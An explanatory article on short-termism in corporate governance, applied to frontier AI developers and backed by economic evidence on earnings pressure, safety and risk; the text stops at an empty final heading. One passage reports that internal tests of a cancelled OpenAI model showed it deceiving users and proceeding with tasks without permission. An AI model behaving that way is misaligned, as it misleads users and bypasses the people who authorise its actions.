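# Short-Termism in Corporate Governance and the Long-Term Risks of Powerful Technologies

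## What is short-termism, and why would it matter for a dangerous technology?

Short-termism means giving up greater value later to raise a company's results or share price soon. It is a topic in corporate governance, the rules and arrangements that determine who directs a company and whom they answer to. Critics of stock markets have long complained about short-termism, often saying that executives cut research or put off maintenance because investors want good figures this quarter. Economists still disagree about how often this happens.

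The complaint is more serious when a company's products could do harm on a very large scale. Today, the most attention goes to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that researchers and other staff feared executives would choose profits over safety when deciding what to release. Both companies responded that they may slow down, and Anthropic added that it may do so even if this hurts the company.

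Founders and lawyers have designed several structures to resist such pressure. One is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Other structures leave control with the founders or give it to a foundation or trust. Whether any of these makes a company safer depends on what is pushing it towards danger, and short-termism is only one possible cause.

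### How investors press managers

Shareholders supply a company's capital and elect its board of directors. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, sets the pay of top managers and approves the largest decisions, while the executives run the business from day to day. Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run the company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Shareholders also have limited liability, so they can lose no more than they invested, however much harm the company does.

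Shareholders seldom give orders about products, and the simplest thing they can do is sell their shares. The Kenan Institute, a business research centre at the University of North Carolina, describes how Netflix beat expectations in one quarter, gave a weaker forecast for the next, and saw its share price fall 9.1%. The institute speculates that the fall would have been larger had Netflix also announced spending on backup streaming capacity and better security. Precautions like these are the spending most exposed to this kind of pressure, because they cost money now and have no visible result when they work.

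Managers care about the share price partly because they own shares. Technology companies in particular pay executives and staff in shares or options that vest over time, meaning that employees gain the right to keep or sell them in stages. Someone with a large block vesting next month has a reason to care about next month's price. Even pay that boards call long-term may cover only a few years. *Taking the Long View of ‘Short-termism’* (Brink News) cites surveys in which directors of American public companies defined "long-term" as three years or less for executive pay. According to *An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the day its shares began trading in November 2026, and one broker had already set a price target.

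A low share price also exposes a company to a hostile takeover, in which a buyer acquires it against the wishes of its board. Columbia Business School, describing research on American anti-takeover laws, notes that private equity firms and hedge funds often install managers who refocus the company on short-term profit, and that even the possibility of a takeover can influence existing executives. Activist investors buy only a small stake, which costs less, and campaign for a change such as the sale of a division or a larger payout to shareholders. If the board refuses, they ask the other shareholders to vote its members out. Founders can reduce that risk with dual-class shares, which carry unequal votes and let founders keep control while selling most of the equity.

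Unequal voting rights give less protection against investors who decline to put in new money. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A company that seeks that much money has to persuade investors first, so this pressure can also affect unlisted companies and founders whom nobody can vote out.

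FCLTGlobal, an organisation that promotes long-term investing, cites a 2016 survey of more than a thousand senior executives and directors, most of whom thought short-term pressure was growing. Such reports are weak evidence of how people respond to the pressure, and they don't show whether giving in to it would be a mistake.

### What counts as short-termism

Slides by the finance professor Zacharias Sautner, *What Do Financial Economists Know About Short Termism?*, define short-termism as actions that focus on short-term gains "at the expense of long-term value". By this definition, an action that brings in money early is short-termist only if it destroys more value than it creates. *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (2022), by the Harvard law professor Mark Roe, adds that the later cost must fall on the company itself and must exceed the early profit after proper discounting to present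 value.

Discounting is the ordinary practice of valuing a future sum at less than the same sum today, because money in hand can earn a return. Suppose a company can save $40 million now by skipping maintenance, but will lose $100 million in ten years as a result. If investors could earn 8% a year elsewhere at similar risk, the future loss is equivalent to 100/1.08¹⁰, or about $46 million today. Skipping the maintenance therefore destroys about $6 million of value, and skipping it anyway to raise this year's profit is short-termism. If the saving were $50 million, skipping the maintenance would be the right decision, but an outsider would see a company neglecting its equipment in both cases.

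Short-termism can also take the form of too high a discount rate. A manager who applies 15% where 8% is correct will value the future bill at about $25 million, so the $40 million saving will seem to outweigh it.

The right choice also depends on what the company could do with the money. A company should cancel a research project with poor prospects, however long its horizon. Financial economists formalise this point in a model, summarised on the research site VoxEU, in which shareholders design a manager's pay to divide the manager's limited effort between current profit and future growth. The best contract favours growth when growth prospects are good and current profit when they are poor, so a company with poor prospects would waste money by copying the long-term style of a fast-growing one. In the same model, if impatient investors whose discount rate is too high take control, each extra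 percentage point in that rate lowers the value of the whole company by roughly 2.5%, and creditors lose proportionally more than shareholders.

Short-termism is hard to observe because outsiders can see that a company cut a project but rarely know what the project was worth. *Corporate Short-Termism*, a research review by Wiersema, Koo and colleagues, attributes the "fragmented understanding" of its causes and effects to the difficulty of measuring it.

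### Short horizons, externalities and rivalry

A company may take too much risk with a powerful technology because its decision-makers focus too much on the short term. For instance, an executive whose cash bonus depends on this year's profit might skip a safety check, expecting to leave before the company has to pay for any resulting accident. Such an accident would hurt the company as well as others, so its shareholders have a reason to fix the problem. They can pay executives in shares that must be kept for many years, or give the board more protection from investors who want immediate results.

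Lengthening anyone's horizon does much less when the harm falls on outsiders. Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the company and so does not enter its accounts. In *The Puzzle of Short-Termism*, Greenfield (2011) presents the tendency to push costs outwards as a fact of economics rather than a moral failing, because a company exists to make money for the people it counts in its calculations and gains by leaving costs to others unless law or contract limits it. Roe's example is the chemical company DuPont, which discharged a toxic chemical from its Teflon production for six decades, even though it knew of the danger and could have reduced the pollution inexpensively. DuPont had a reputation as a patient company, and a shareholder who held its stock for all sixty years still made money from the pollution. Roe proposes remedies that make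 the company pay, such as regulation, liability (with punitive damages if needed) and rewards for whistleblowers.

Roe applies the distinction to six common complaints about large corporations. Underinvestment, falling research spending and excessive share buybacks could all come from a short horizon. He argues that environmental damage, mistreatment of employees and the financial risks behind the 2008 crisis are chiefly externalities, though politicians and commentators often blame short-termism for them too. Many policymakers and investors disagree, and hold that a company that thinks further ahead will treat the environment and its workers better. Their view has some merit where the harm leads to fines, lawsuits or lost customers for the company, and Roe accepts that longer-term thinking makes companies count those costs. The dispute is over how much of the harm the company ends up paying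 for. For a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, that share may be tiny, because limited liability leaves other people to bear any damage that exceeds what the company owns.

Fear of a rival is a different motive, because it can move people who are patient and care about outsiders. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive explained that such unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". Anthropic calls this a collective action problem in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It argues that if one developer stopped to put safeguards in place while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

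This reasoning could be right even though it also suits a company that wants to keep selling. If it is, the remedy has to bind the company's competitors at the same time. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, should one become necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Countries face the same difficulty. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause, saying that China would not join it (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

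Rivalry overlaps with externality, and Roe would probably treat much of it as the same thing. He imagines an oil executive who worries about the climate but reasons that cutting one company's emissions would slash its profits without preventing the catastrophe. The AI developer goes further, arguing that holding back alone could make matters worse by giving the lead to somebody less careful. A law making each company pay for the harm it does would change the oil executive's calculation. But it might not sway a developer who sincerely believes that a rival's victory is the greater danger, particularly if the rival operates where no such law applies.

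### One early release, several explanations

Suppose a company has a new model ready with a month of safety testing left, and its chief executive decides to release the model now. The decision might be short-sighted. Perhaps a block of the executive's shares vests soon, and a serious failure next year would cost the company more in lost customers and lawsuits than a month of early sales would earn. But perhaps the worst plausible outcome is that criminals use the model to attack hospitals that have never been customers, and the company would never pay more than a fraction of the damage. In that case, even a shareholder who planned to hold the stock for fifty years might approve of the release. Or perhaps the executive would gladly wait the month, and even accept full liability, but has heard that a competitor is about to launch.

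These decisions look identical from outside, but the executive would have decided differently in one case if pay had depended on the company's value ten years on, in another if the company had been billed for the harm to the hospitals, and in the third if the competitor had been certain to wait too. A short horizon looks like the natural explanation for all three because revenue comes at once and any harm comes later. Staff who fear that their employer will put "profits over safety", as Mills found at OpenAI and Anthropic, could have any of these cases in mind.

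Time also turns some harms into externalities. Roe lists the ways a company's liability fades: the company may close or merge, the link between its act and the injury becomes harder to prove, and the deadline for suing passes. A company that ignores a harm thirty years off may have correctly concluded that it will never have to pay for it, even if it appears to be discounting the future too steeply.

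Competition can make releasing a product quickly a sound long-term choice for a company. If its leaders believe that next year's race will decide who holds the market for a decade, an early release may serve even the most patient shareholders, and by Roe's test it is not short-termism. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model with a high capability for severe harm, but lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI promises to admit the change publicly, check that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

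Companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, at most weeks before its planned launch, Maxwell Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI cancelled it because internal tests showed that it deceived users more than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The decision is evidence against the crude view that executives can't see past the current quarter. It is weaker evidence that companies take externalities into account, because an agent that misleads its own users is bad for business, and a company that cared only about its long-run profit might have cancelled it too. A harder test would be whether a company would cancel a model that served paying customers well but endangered everyone else.

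A law requiring every developer to finish its testing would solve the problem in the imagined case whatever the executive's motive, at least for the companies it covers. Remedies inside the company each address only some motives. Longer vesting periods do nothing about a competitor's launch date, and a founder with secure control can be as indifferent to people outside the company as any hedge fund. Tom Gosling (2022), in *Missing the Target*, a review of Roe's book of that name, draws the same lesson for public policy, arguing that governments have focused on taxing buybacks and restraining activist shareholders when they needed regulators strong enough to make companies bear the costs they now pass on to society.

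## Does the stock market make companies neglect the long term?

Short holding periods can't fully explain short-sighted management, although people often blame it on investors who hold shares for only weeks or months. If a company modernises a factory and investors understand what the work will be worth in ten years, the share price rises now, and somebody who sells tomorrow still gains. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* makes this point and concludes that anyone who blames short-term trading has to show where real markets fail to price investments this way.

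The stock market might make companies neglect the long term if managers try to fool investors by inflating current profits. In the 1980s many economists rejected this idea, arguing that investors who price shares sensibly should see through the trick, so a manager who cares about the share price has no reason to try it. The economist Jeremy Stein showed that managers may try it even when it fools nobody.

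### How managers get trapped

In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) imagines a company whose underlying earning power drifts slowly from year to year. Each year's profit reflects that earning power plus some luck, and investors see only the total. The manager can raise this year's profit at the expense of next year's, for instance by neglecting customers or charging prices that will drive them away, which Stein calls borrowing against future earnings. Investors cannot see how much the manager borrows. The first dollar borrowed costs the company no more than the return investors ordinarily require, but each further dollar costs more because the company must give up better projects.

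In Stein's model, managers care about today's share price as well as long-run profit because they sell a fixed fraction of their shares each year. That fraction can also represent the chance of a takeover or the company's need to raise money by issuing new shares.

Suppose the company would earn $100 million in an average year without any borrowing, it pays out all its profit as dividends, and its investors require a 10% return. They have learned from experience to treat 10 cents of each unexpected dollar of profit as permanent. At a 10% return, an extra 10 cents a year forever is worth $1, so each unexpected dollar of profit adds $1 to the company's market value.

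Now suppose the manager sells a fifth of their shares every year. In proportion to the manager's holding, each dollar of profit borrowed from next year brings $1 in dividends and another 20 cents from selling a fifth of the shares at the higher price. Next year's cost falls only on the four-fifths that the manager has kept. The manager will therefore give up as much as $1.65 of next year's profit to gain a dollar now (0.8 × 1.65/1.10 = 1.20). Shareholders who plan to keep their shares would want the manager to give up no more than $1.10. In effect, the manager rejects any hidden investment that returns less than 65%, although a 10% return would be enough for those shareholders.

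Suppose the manager reaches that limit after borrowing $10 million, which costs $13.75 million to repay the next year. Each year the company then borrows $10 million and repays $13.75 million, so it reports $96.25 million on average. Investors understand this and value the company at $962.5 million, while an honest company would be worth $1 billion.

An honest manager who stopped this borrowing would lose money. The company would still have to repay last year's borrowing, so it would report $86.25 million. Investors, still assuming the usual $10 million of borrowing, would conclude that the underlying business had done $10 million worse than normal. They would treat a tenth of that shortfall as permanent and value the company at $10 million less, even though its future profits had improved by $13.75 million. On the same scale as before, the manager would lose $12 million in dividends and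 share sales to gain $10 million later.

Investors can't end the problem by deciding to trust managers, because inflated profits would then pass for real ones. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who would both gain from cooperating each have a reason not to. His general result is

c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα/r].

Here c′(b) is the profit the manager gives up next year for the last dollar borrowed, r is investors' required return, π is the weight the manager puts on today's share price, and α is the share of a profit surprise that investors treat as permanent. When π is zero, the manager stops borrowing once c′(b) reaches 1 + r, as shareholders would want. The distortion grows with both π and α.

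The model depends on the borrowing being hard to see. Investors can easily identify a new factory, so managers have less to gain by cancelling one. They are more likely to cut what looks like ordinary running costs, such as efforts to keep customers loyal.

This also weakens some popular evidence that the stock market doesn't discourage investment. The economist Michael Jensen pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment. Stein replies that if short-sighted managers approve only projects with exceptional returns, the announcement of any project is very good news. Jensen also pointed to young technology companies that have high share prices despite losing money. Stein answers that investors put little weight on current profits when a company's main product doesn't exist yet, because those profits reveal little about the company. Mature companies may face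 much more pressure over current profits.

Jensen offered a rival account, in which managers may spend shareholders' money on poor projects because they enjoy running a large company, and the threat of a takeover or a falling share price restrains them. Both accounts predict that this pressure will reduce spending, but they differ on whether the lost projects were any good.

### Evidence from executives and company accounts

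For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. Among respondents at listed companies, 85.1% considered it important for quarterly earnings to match those of the same quarter of the previous year, and 73.5% considered it important to match the analysts' consensus forecast. In an earlier version of the paper, Graham and colleagues reported that 78% said they would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth.

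About half of those surveyed also said they would turn down a worthwhile project to avoid missing the consensus. The exact share is unclear because a 2005 draft by Graham and colleagues refers to a majority, while *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) cites the same survey and puts the share at "almost half".

These are survey answers, and executives may like to blame the stock market for choices they would have made anyway, but what they admitted was unflattering. Duke's Fuqua School of Business' *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value* quotes one of the researchers, who was surprised that finance chiefs admitted to changing real business decisions rather than adjusting the accounts. The survey took place in late 2003, soon after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, so respondents may have been more willing to admit to delaying a project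 than to adjusting the accounts. Matching earnings from the same quarter a year earlier mattered to 90.2% of respondents at profitable companies but only 68.9% at unprofitable ones, which fits Stein's remark about start-ups.

Terry looked for evidence of this behaviour in the accounts of about 1,500 American listed companies from 1990 to 2018. Companies were almost 1.8 times as likely to beat analysts' profit forecasts narrowly as to miss them narrowly. Research and development (R&D) spending grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly at companies that just met their forecasts than at companies that just missed, and selling and administrative costs grew 3.5 points more slowly. He found no clear difference in spending on buildings and equipment. This fits with accounting rules, which spread those costs over years but deduct R&D from profit at once. The companies that just met their forecasts also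 had slower growth in patents over the following four years.

The 4.4-point gap suggests manipulation, because research should have grown at about the same rate in both groups if only luck separated a narrow hit from a narrow miss. It does not measure the effect of meeting a forecast or how much pressure reduces research. Terry states that the comparison is not causal. Some companies meet a forecast because they cut research, and healthier companies can more easily make such a cut.

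Managers seem to have good reason to care about meeting the forecast. Top executives at companies that just met it earned 3.6% more than those at companies that just missed it, and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave the following year, when the average departure rate was 12.3%.

To estimate the wider effects, Terry built a model of the economy in which managers would spend more on research than shareholders want, because they gain prestige from it or enjoy running a bigger operation. Boards respond by cutting managers' pay when profits fall short of the forecast. After fitting the model to company data, he estimates that this pressure raises the value of the average company by about 1.25%, but that removing it would speed up economic growth by 0.047 percentage points a year and raise social welfare by about 1.1%. Society would gain even though shareholders would lose, because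 a company's research also benefits its customers and other companies that build on it.

Terry's model doesn't fully support either side. If short-termism means sacrificing a company's own long-run value, the pressure in the model mostly isn't short-termism, because shareholders come out ahead even though managers sometimes cut good projects to reach a target. The loss is an externality that falls on outsiders.

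However, the model's finding that the pressure benefits shareholders follows partly from its assumptions. In the model, boards choose the amount of pressure that maximises the company's value, and they could choose none, so the pressure can't make shareholders worse off. The data determine only how much shareholders gain. In Stein's account, the pressure comes from investors whom boards don't control, and it could easily exceed the useful amount.

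Another approach is to compare listed companies with private ones, whose owners don't watch a share price every day. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, matched American companies of similar size in the same industries. The private companies invested substantially more, and increased their investment more when opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as Stein's model would predict, since a large reaction means a high α.

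Companies choose whether to list, though, and matching on size and industry can't remove every difference between them. *The Long and the Short of It* (Naomi Feldman, Laura Kawano and colleagues, 2018) used American corporate tax returns and found that listed companies invested more overall than private ones, particularly in R&D. Companies shifted their investment towards R&D after listing and cut it back after going private. Listing may increase the pressure for early profit but also supply money for risky projects that a bank would refuse to finance. The net effect could therefore differ between a steady manufacturer and a young technology company.

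### The sceptics' case

If stock markets were seriously depriving companies of investment, the damage should be visible in the economy as a whole. In *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact*, Roe (2018) agrees with critics that share trading and activist campaigns increased, then looks for evidence of that damage.

He finds little sign of them. American companies' spending on buildings and equipment had fallen relative to the economy, but so had spending in Germany, Japan and other rich countries where stock markets and activists matter less. Companies were buying back far more of their own shares after the 2008 financial crisis, but they were also borrowing more at low interest rates, and ended up with more cash than before. R&D spending was rising. The five most valuable American companies, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, all spent heavily on research, and investors were buying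 shares in newly listed companies that had no profits.

Roe also criticises the studies of individual companies. Even if a group of listed companies does too little research, the economy need not suffer much, because start-ups backed by venture capital can take up the same ideas and may develop them better.

In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), Steven Kaplan of the University of Chicago observes that critics have accused American companies of short-termism since around 1980. If the critics were right, he argues, companies that had neglected their futures for decades should by now be earning poor profits. Instead, their profits were near record levels, and share prices were high relative to earnings, which makes little sense if investors care only about the next few quarters.

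Payouts to shareholders seem to be better evidence for the critics, but on their own they overstate how much money leaves listed companies. Between 2007 and 2016, the large companies in the S&P 500 index paid out about 96% of their net income through dividends and buybacks. Jesse Fried and Charles Wang (2019), in *Short-Termism and Capital Flows*, point out that shareholders also put money back in by buying newly issued shares, and that much of this money goes to smaller companies outside the index. A dividend from an old company can therefore finance a young one. Across all listed companies, payouts minus new share issues came to only about 41% of net income.

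Together, these arguments make it hard to believe that the stock market causes severe short-termism, but they are weaker evidence against a moderate effect. The effect on growth that Terry estimates, about 0.05 percentage points a year, would be too small to see in Roe's national figures. Rising R&D spending doesn't show that companies spent enough on it, and Roe accepts that nobody knows what the right amount would have been. The high share prices Kaplan cites also fit Stein's model, in which investors value the future correctly but managers still neglect some of it. High profits could also come from weak competition.

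Both Stein and Jensen expect pressure to reduce investment, so the amount that companies invest can't settle the dispute. It would help to study changes in pressure that came from outside the company, and to measure what the extra or missing projects earned. If companies relieved of pressure made further investments that returned more than investors require, Stein would be right about them. Returns below that level would favour Jensen. If investment hardly changed, the pressure probably wasn't strong to begin with. The evidence would have to include spending that the accounts hide, where Stein expects the worst damage and researchers can see least.

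### Would less frequent reporting help?

Changes in how often companies must report their finances come closest to an experiment on this question. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, required half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970. Because companies moved to more frequent reporting at different times, *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, by Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam (2018), could compare those that had just switched with those that had not. Companies that began reporting more often cut their investment substantially. The paper concludes that short-sighted management best explains the pattern.

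Britain's experience, however, suggests that requiring quarterly reports has little effect on investment. The country required companies to publish quarterly statements from 2007 to 2014. Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal, in *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (2017), found no significant effect on companies' investment when the rule began. By the end of 2015, fewer than a tenth of companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports. Those that stopped did not noticeably increase their investment, and they lost some analyst coverage.

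Under the American reform, companies had to publish actual earnings figures, while many British companies met the 2007 rule with a few paragraphs on how business was going. A written description gives investors no number to compare with a forecast, so it may create little of the pressure Stein had in mind. The American companies also reported in a slower market, with fewer analysts and far less other information about them. The British study covers a market closer to today's, and it suggests that removing a requirement changes little once companies and investors are used to quarterly news.

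That matters because the United States may soon try something similar. President Trump called in 2025 for a move to half-yearly reports, and on 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of the three quarterly reports they now file on Form 10-Q. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S* describes the stated aims as lower costs and less short-term pressure.

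The proposal had not become law by late November 2026. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a page last updated on 31 July, lists it as a proposed rule, and Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still treated it as one on 24 November. The commissioners must vote again before any final version takes effect. According to Bloomberg's *SEC Semiannual Reporting Plan Advances to White House for Review* (2026), SEC rules have taken about 18 months on average to go from proposal to final form, which would mean late 2027, though the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has promised to move faster.

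Opposition has been heavy. Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) counts more than 200,000 public comments and cites an Ohio State University tracker that classed 99% of them as opposed. Keep It Quarterly is a campaign against the rule, and people who write to a regulator aren't a representative sample of investors. But Almazora's *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026) reports that the CFA Institute and two associations for financial advisers and planners also object, warning of wider information gaps and higher costs. The Wharton professors think the SEC overstates the benefits of its plan and understates the harms.

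Even if the SEC adopts the rule, many companies may carry on much as before. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance commentary *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026), many of those that switch will probably keep publishing important financial information every quarter, at least at first. This helps them communicate with investors and raise money, and makes it simpler for the company and its executives to trade in its shares. Investors have also usually learned the quarter's earnings before the formal report arrives, as the title of Rice Business' *10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News, So Why Keep It?* indicates. A company that drops the report but keeps the earnings announcement would have less paperwork but still face a quarterly earnings target.

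### What investors in frontier AI are impatient for

Investors in frontier AI have been financing research and computing on a scale that few industries have seen, although the usual fear is that investors will cut research funding to get profits sooner. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and said he expected its annualized revenue to be a little over $20 billion by the end of that year. Anthropic committed in the same month to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, and a year later it raised its record sum from the stock market.

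These commitments are evidence against the idea that investors refuse to wait for profits, but weaker evidence that investors have long horizons. Much of the early money came from private investors and from suppliers such as Microsoft, which had their own reasons to want the industry to grow. And, as with the factory modernisation, an investor can finance a project that pays off in ten years while planning to sell to another investor in ten months. That plan only requires enthusiasm for the project to last until the sale.

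The commitments may also increase the pressure on the companies that make them. In Stein's model, a company with little spare cash has to care more about its current share price because it will soon need to sell new shares. An AI developer with hundreds of billions of dollars of computing to pay for is in that position for years, whether or not it is listed. Investors who don't expect a profit yet will judge it by measures such as revenue growth, the number of users and how its newest model compares with a rival's, all of which a new release can improve at once.

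So a developer may be tempted to release sooner while leaving its research budget untouched. Investors can see a data centre and may reward the company for building it. An extra month of safety testing is much closer to Stein's hidden investments, because it delays revenue and outsiders can't easily tell what it achieved. Releasing early is then like borrowing from next year's earnings, since it brings in sales now and leaves the failures, repairs and lost customers for later. If investors expect a new model every few months, they may be unable to tell a developer that holds one back for further testing from one whose research has stalled, much as they can't tell Stein's honest manager from the head of a failing business.

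This extends the model, and none of the studies of earnings targets measured release dates. Rivalry between developers could produce the same haste without pressure from investors. An early release also does not necessarily cause harm, and the effect of financial pressure on accidents and pollution needs separate evidence. A developer can also try to escape the trap by explaining why it delayed or cancelled a release. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, investors could learn that the model had deceived users in tests, so they did not have to guess why there was a gap in the schedule. But such an explanation helps only if investors believe it, and a company whose new model was merely disappointing would have good reason to offer the same one.

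## Does short-term pressure make companies less safe?

A company that is about to miss its profit forecast can postpone maintenance, shorten training or ask its staff to work faster. Its accounts won't show any of these as a cut in safety, so safety is like the hidden investments that Stein expected managers to sacrifice first. Researchers can rarely observe such decisions, but they can measure the injuries, pollution and bad loans that may follow.

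### Injuries at work

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury rates at American companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' earnings forecasts with rates at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. It used Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) injury records for individual stores and factories. The sample contained 35,350 yearly records from 868 companies, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). Between 2002 and 2011, about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or narrowly beat their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others (OHS Insider, *New Study Finds Efforts Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*). The first rate is about 12% higher.

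The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), the two researchers' post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, adds that the link was weaker in heavily unionised industries and in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation. It was also weaker at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

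The main weakness of this evidence is that something else could cause both the injuries and the narrowly met forecasts. A company with a late rush of orders may work its staff harder, have more accidents and meet its forecast without anyone cutting corners. Analysts' attention may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, and more discussion of safety on their earnings calls. This and the earlier finding could both be right, since a company may be safer because analysts watch it and still take more risks in a year when it is a cent short of its forecast.

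If short-term pressure from the stock market makes companies less safe, injuries should fall when a company leaves the market. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied listed American companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. In these buyouts, an investment firm acquires the whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money. The researchers matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry and compared injuries in the four years before and after the purchase. Relative to the matched workplaces, injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees a year, or 11.1% to 15.0% of the earlier rate. The fall began in the second year after the purchase, roughly when new working routines would start to have an effect.

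The new owners don't seem to have achieved this by hiding injuries, because OSHA inspectors who arrived without notice became 22% to 29% less likely to find a serious violation. The companies didn't simply get rid of dangerous jobs either, since they cut more staff at the workplaces that were already safer.

It is much less certain that relief from stock market pressure caused the improvement. Injuries fell further at companies that many analysts had followed and at those whose large shareholders had traded often, which suggests that it did. But the first pattern is hard to reconcile with the finding that companies with more attention from analysts have fewer injuries. A former private equity executive told the researchers that buyers sometimes planned for earnings to drop for two years, an option that listed companies lacked. But the new owners also sold off distracting businesses and monitored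 operations more closely. *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (2018), an earlier draft, linked the fall in injuries to relief from market pressure, while the later version calls any such conclusion speculative. Private equity firms also aren't especially patient. They usually plan to sell within several years, and the companies whose injury rates fell most were the most likely to return to the stock market.

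Evidence from coal mining is similar but may have a different cause. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that American mines became much less safe under listed owners, mainly where productivity rose most. They attribute this partly to private owners' ties with local communities. An owner who lives among the miners may pay for their safety even without ever recovering the cost. A listed company would lack that motive even if its shareholders were very patient.

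### Pollution and bad loans

Employers bear some of the cost of injuries through lost work, insurance and fines, but companies pay almost nothing for the greenhouse gases they emit, so emissions are a better test of how owners treat outsiders. In *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, Shive and Forster (2019) studied emissions that American facilities reported to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 2007 and 2016. They found that independent private companies emitted 33% less than listed ones, after allowing for industry, state, size, debt and other differences. In separate data on the largest emitters, the gap was 72%. The independent companies were also less likely to incur EPA penalties.

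These large gaps are based on few companies, since only 8.4% of the companies with emissions data were independent and private. The most common kind of private energy company was the cooperative, which belongs to its customers and returns its profits to them, so it differs from a listed utility in purpose as well as time horizon. The result also depends on the statistical adjustments. Before adjustment, the independent companies emitted more per dollar of revenue than the listed ones.

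Shive and Forster's evidence on short-term pressure itself is mixed. Listed companies emitted more when one measure of earnings pressure was higher, but also when the chief executive had a generous severance agreement, which should make a manager worry less about the next quarter. Takeover defences made no difference. In theory, having many small shareholders might even reduce pollution. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* argues that a small shareholder gives up less profit than a large one for the same cleaner air, so should want the company to spend more on avoiding pollution.

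Companies owned by private equity firms emitted about as much as listed companies, while injuries fell after buyouts. Together, these findings suggest that new owners fix the problems that cost them money and leave the rest, but the two studies cover different companies and neither tested that explanation.

Banks are closer to a technology with tail risk, since a risky loan earns interest at once and may not fail for years. In *The Stock Market and Bank Risk-Taking*, Falato and Scharfstein (2025) used the confidential ratings that American supervisors give banks after examining their capital, loans and management. They compared banks that went public with banks that filed to do so and then withdrew for reasons apparently unrelated to how risky they were. The banks that went public took more risk, which improved their results at first but worsened them later. Risk rose most where investors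 cared more about short-term performance and where chief executives had more short-term pay.

Alpha Architect's *Bank Risk Taking* reports that the sample covered 276 bank holding companies between 1990 and 2012, and describes the increase in risk as economically meaningful. Supervisors' ratings worsened even after the researchers controlled for balance-sheet changes that investors could see. Banks seem to have taken some of the extra risk in areas such as lending standards and internal controls, as Stein's model would predict. Selling shares also gives a bank more capital to absorb losses, which could justify taking more risk, but risk rose even at banks that had raised little capital.

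This is the best of the four comparisons, because all the banks had wanted to list. Its validity still depends on why some withdrew. If investors were losing interest in cautious banks, or if cautious managers were quicker to call off a sale, the two groups' risk-taking would have diverged even if listing had no effect. The supervisors' ratings also measure danger to the bank rather than harm to other people. *Bank Risk-Taking and the Real Economy*, by Falato, Favara and Scharfstein, examines effects outside the banks. It finds that listed banks relaxed mortgage standards much more than private ones during the American housing boom, with effects on employment and consumption in the counties where they lent.

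### Reactors and hedge funds

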